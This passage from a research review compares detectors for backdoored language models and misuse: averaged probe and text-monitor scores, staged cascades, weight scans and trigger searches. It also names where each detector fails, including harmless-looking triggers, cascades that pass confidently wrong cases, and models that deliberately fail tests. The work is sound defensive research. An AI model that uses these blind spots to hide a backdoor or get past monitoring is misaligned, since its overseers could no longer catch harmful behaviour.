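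A learned combination fits its weights to labelled examples. Gao trained monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals on both activations and the visible text. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they caught 64% and 72% of positive cases, respectively. At 10%, they caught 74% and 78%.

Gao also points out that no rule based on a model's activations can beat the best possible rule based on all the text the model reads, because the model computes its activations from that text. Real text monitors fall well short of that best rule, and the gap is probably widest for backdoors. For example, a coding question from 2024 looks harmless to any reader and is dangerous only because of the suspect model's weights.

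Learning how much weight to give each detector requires labelled triggered prompts, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor does not have. Weighting the detectors equally avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee an improvement over a single detector. When EleutherAI averaged an activation score with an attribution score on its quirky models, the average performed slightly worse than the activation score alone.

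The best evidence for averaging detectors' scores comes from tests on jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Averaging a linear probe with a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also did better than averaging two text classifiers, even though the second text classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

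This is probably because the probe's and the text classifier's rankings of the attacks differed more than the two text classifiers' rankings did. The team chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which makes the averages look better, but equal weights worked almost as well for combining the probe and the Haiku classifier.

### Staged checks

Averaging requires running every detector on every input. A staged check, or cascade, saves money by running a cheap monitor on every input and an expensive one on only some of them.

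In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe. The team ran the system on real traffic for a month, recording its decisions without acting on them, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a text classifier on every exchange.

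The evidence that the system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade that used a small text classifier instead of the probe. Even if both systems were equally hard to break, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system had a lower error than either component alone. Another setting had a lower error than the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error measure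 gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so here too the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a third cascade, which looks for high-stakes requests, where a bad answer could do serious harm. It sends the cases closest to the probe's median score to a second model and averages the two scores. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes requests and the best language model alone caught 55%. For the combinations, the paper reports only AUROCs. By that measure, adding a small text model improved on the probe even though the text model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Combining the probe with the best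 language model nearly matched that model alone and used much less compute.

The most recent comparison also suggests that probes and text monitors have different strengths. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) tested a probe on long sessions with AI agents. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor based on the Kimi K3 model caught 72.7%. In one session, a user presented the destruction of a company's records as routine housekeeping. The probe flagged the request and the agent's command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

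On short, isolated requests, all three text monitors in the study did better than the probe at low false positive rates. At the strictest setting, the probe flagged 2% of harmless security questions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.13%. Each monitor was tested separately, so these results do not show how much combining them would help. The probe reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% with 64 users, or by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the wider record of comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed.

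All these teams trained their probes on labelled examples of the harm they wanted to detect, and none tested backdoors. The closest test on a backdoor was of Pallakonda and colleagues' two-stage monitor for agents' commands.

Staging also adds a way to fail, because the second monitor never checks a bad case that the first one confidently clears. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measured this on disguised harmful text. With a narrow band of "uncertain" scores, the cascade sent only 6% of the disguised samples to the second monitor, because the first was often confident and wrong. A wider band sent 55% and raised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, by 33 points. It also lost much of the saving from running the second monitor less often.

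The same problem would affect the cascade that Keenan and colleagues propose, in which a fast activation monitor screens prompts before their own method checks them. Their published AUROCs allow a rough estimate of the saving in computation, assuming that scores for clean and triggered prompts are normally distributed with equal spread. TED, one of the activation monitors they tested, had an AUROC of 0.972 on the well-established deployment tag. To forward 95% of triggered prompts, it would also have to forward about one clean prompt in seven. On the trigger that the model infers from a biography, its AUROC was 0.761, and the same target would require forwarding about three clean prompts in four. The cascade would then save only about a quarter of the computation needed to check every prompt with their method. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot tell which case applies.

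### A system from download to daily use

A full system would use different detectors at different times, starting before anyone runs the model for real work.

**Scanning the weights and searching for triggers.** If the model is sold as an exact copy of a public release, the inspector can check this by comparing the files. Otherwise, the inspector can look for edited neurons and run a trigger scanner such as Microsoft's. These scans can find a backdoor before it does any harm, even if its trigger never appears in ordinary prompts. A trigger scanner also produces a string that a reviewer can test. Most of the scanner's computation goes into sampling hundreds of texts from the model and trying many candidate strings.

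**Comparing the model with a reference.** Activation-matched finetuning can point to triggers that are topics or attitudes, which a search for recurring strings is likely to miss. It can also reveal behaviours that have no trigger in the usual sense, such as deliberately failing multiple-choice tests. Each audit takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run, and a person must then read the ranked prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues' experiments on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took tens of GPU-hours in total.

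These two stages can help each other. Of 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model, only one was relevant, and activation matching ranked it in the top two. That text asks why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it scored 7.4 standard deviations above normal. Microsoft's scanner could not have found it, because the scanner needs a recurring string and a single text contains none. A text picked at random would rank in the top two only 0.4% of the time, though this is one text from one model. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest sampling many more texts and ranking them the same way, though generating text takes much more compute than scoring existing prompts.

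**Monitoring prompts and actions** gives the operator another chance to stop a backdoor that the scans missed, and it is the only stage that can block a particular harmful reply or command. A monitor that reads an agent's commands can work even if the model's activations look normal. An activation monitor may catch harm that is hard to recognise in the output, such as a subtle security hole. A probe adds very little computing, but a text monitor requires running a second language model, and Keenan and colleagues' method takes many seconds per input.

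**Reviewing the alarms.** A person or an auditing agent can compare the flagged behaviour with what the developer intended, to tell a backdoor from a harmless feature. This stage takes the most resources per case. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way to automate part of the review. A language model reads the highest-ranked prompts, guesses the trigger, and writes two sets of new prompts, one meant to activate the backdoor and a similar one without the suspected trigger. The suspect model answers both sets. If the first set gets higher anomaly scores and its answers share some odd behaviour, the results support the guess. Otherwise the language model tries again, until its confidence is high enough or its budget runs out.

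The team has not tested this procedure. AuditBench's investigator gained little on average from tools that read activations, so an agent that receives results from five detectors may not use them well.

Researchers have tried only a few of these combinations on models with known hidden behaviours:

| Combination | Status |
|---|---|
| Semantic drift and canary questions | Tested on 40 responses from one model |
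| Command classifier, then a language model judge | Tested on 10,007 commands, with one harmful command |
| Activation scores and attribution scores | Tested on quirky models, with no average gain |
| Curvature and refusal measures | Tested on *ToxScreen* models |
| Activation matching on leaked text | Tried on one model |
| Activation probe and text monitor | Tested on jailbreaks and other misuse, not on backdoors |
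| Fast activation monitor, then correlation with trusted data | Proposed |
| Trigger search by a language model, guided by activation matching | Proposed |
| Scan, reference comparison and monitoring as one system | Proposed |

The last row matters most, because separate tests cannot show how far the stages' failures overlap. Suppose a scan misses 12% of backdoored models and a monitor misses 9% of triggered prompts, rates similar to some published results. If the failures are independent, about 1% of triggered prompts escape both. If the monitor fails mainly on the models the scan missed, up to 9% escape. Somebody would have to run the whole system on one varied collection of backdoored and clean models to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

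### Replacing specific tests or adding to them

A developer with a good general anomaly detector might want to drop the tests built for sleeper agents, because those tests find only what their designers expected and could all miss a new kind of backdoor. McKenzie and colleagues raise a similar concern about probes. Developers have to choose in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, so the probes won't cover any concept they overlook. Each additional test also needs maintenance and produces its own false alarms.

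The argument against replacing specific tests with general detectors is that general detectors are less sensitive to familiar attacks, as in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' tests, and more easily set off by unusual but harmless inputs, such as Feng and colleagues' conversations in Swahili. An alarm from a specific test is also easier to act on, since a reviewer can learn much more from a recovered trigger than from a high anomaly score.

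Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of backdoors are of a kind that developers expect. A specific test catches 90% of these and none of the others, with a 1% false positive rate. A general detector catches 60% of all backdoors, with a 5% false positive rate. The two detectors' errors are independent.

| System | Expected backdoors caught | Other backdoors caught | All backdoors caught | False positives |
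|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 90% | 0% | 63% | 1% |
| General detector | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Either one fires | 96% | 60% | 85% | 6% |

Replacing the specific test with the general detector would slightly lower overall detection and produce five times as many false alarms. Keeping both would raise detection to 85%. The developer could instead use the general detector alone and loosen it until it flags 6% of clean cases, as the two do together, but with normally distributed scores this would raise its detection rate only to about 63%. On these assumptions, the specific test is worth keeping unless it covers less than about a tenth of all backdoors.

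Researchers who build general detectors do not recommend using them alone. Keenan and colleagues say their method complements activation-based detectors rather than replacing them, mainly because of how much computation it needs. They leave measuring how different its errors are and testing it in an ensemble to future work. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor, and advise using their method alongside other audits. McKenzie and colleagues consider it risky to base critical decisions on a single probe, because an attacker can craft inputs that fool it.

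Some specific tests will still become redundant. A developer can find them by running every detector on the same test models and counting the backdoors that each detector alone catches. If a specific test catches nothing that the others miss, removing it loses no detections on those models and avoids its false alarms. However, the result depends on the choice of test models. A test for fixed strings will look redundant if every string in the collection is as easy to find as the deployment tag.
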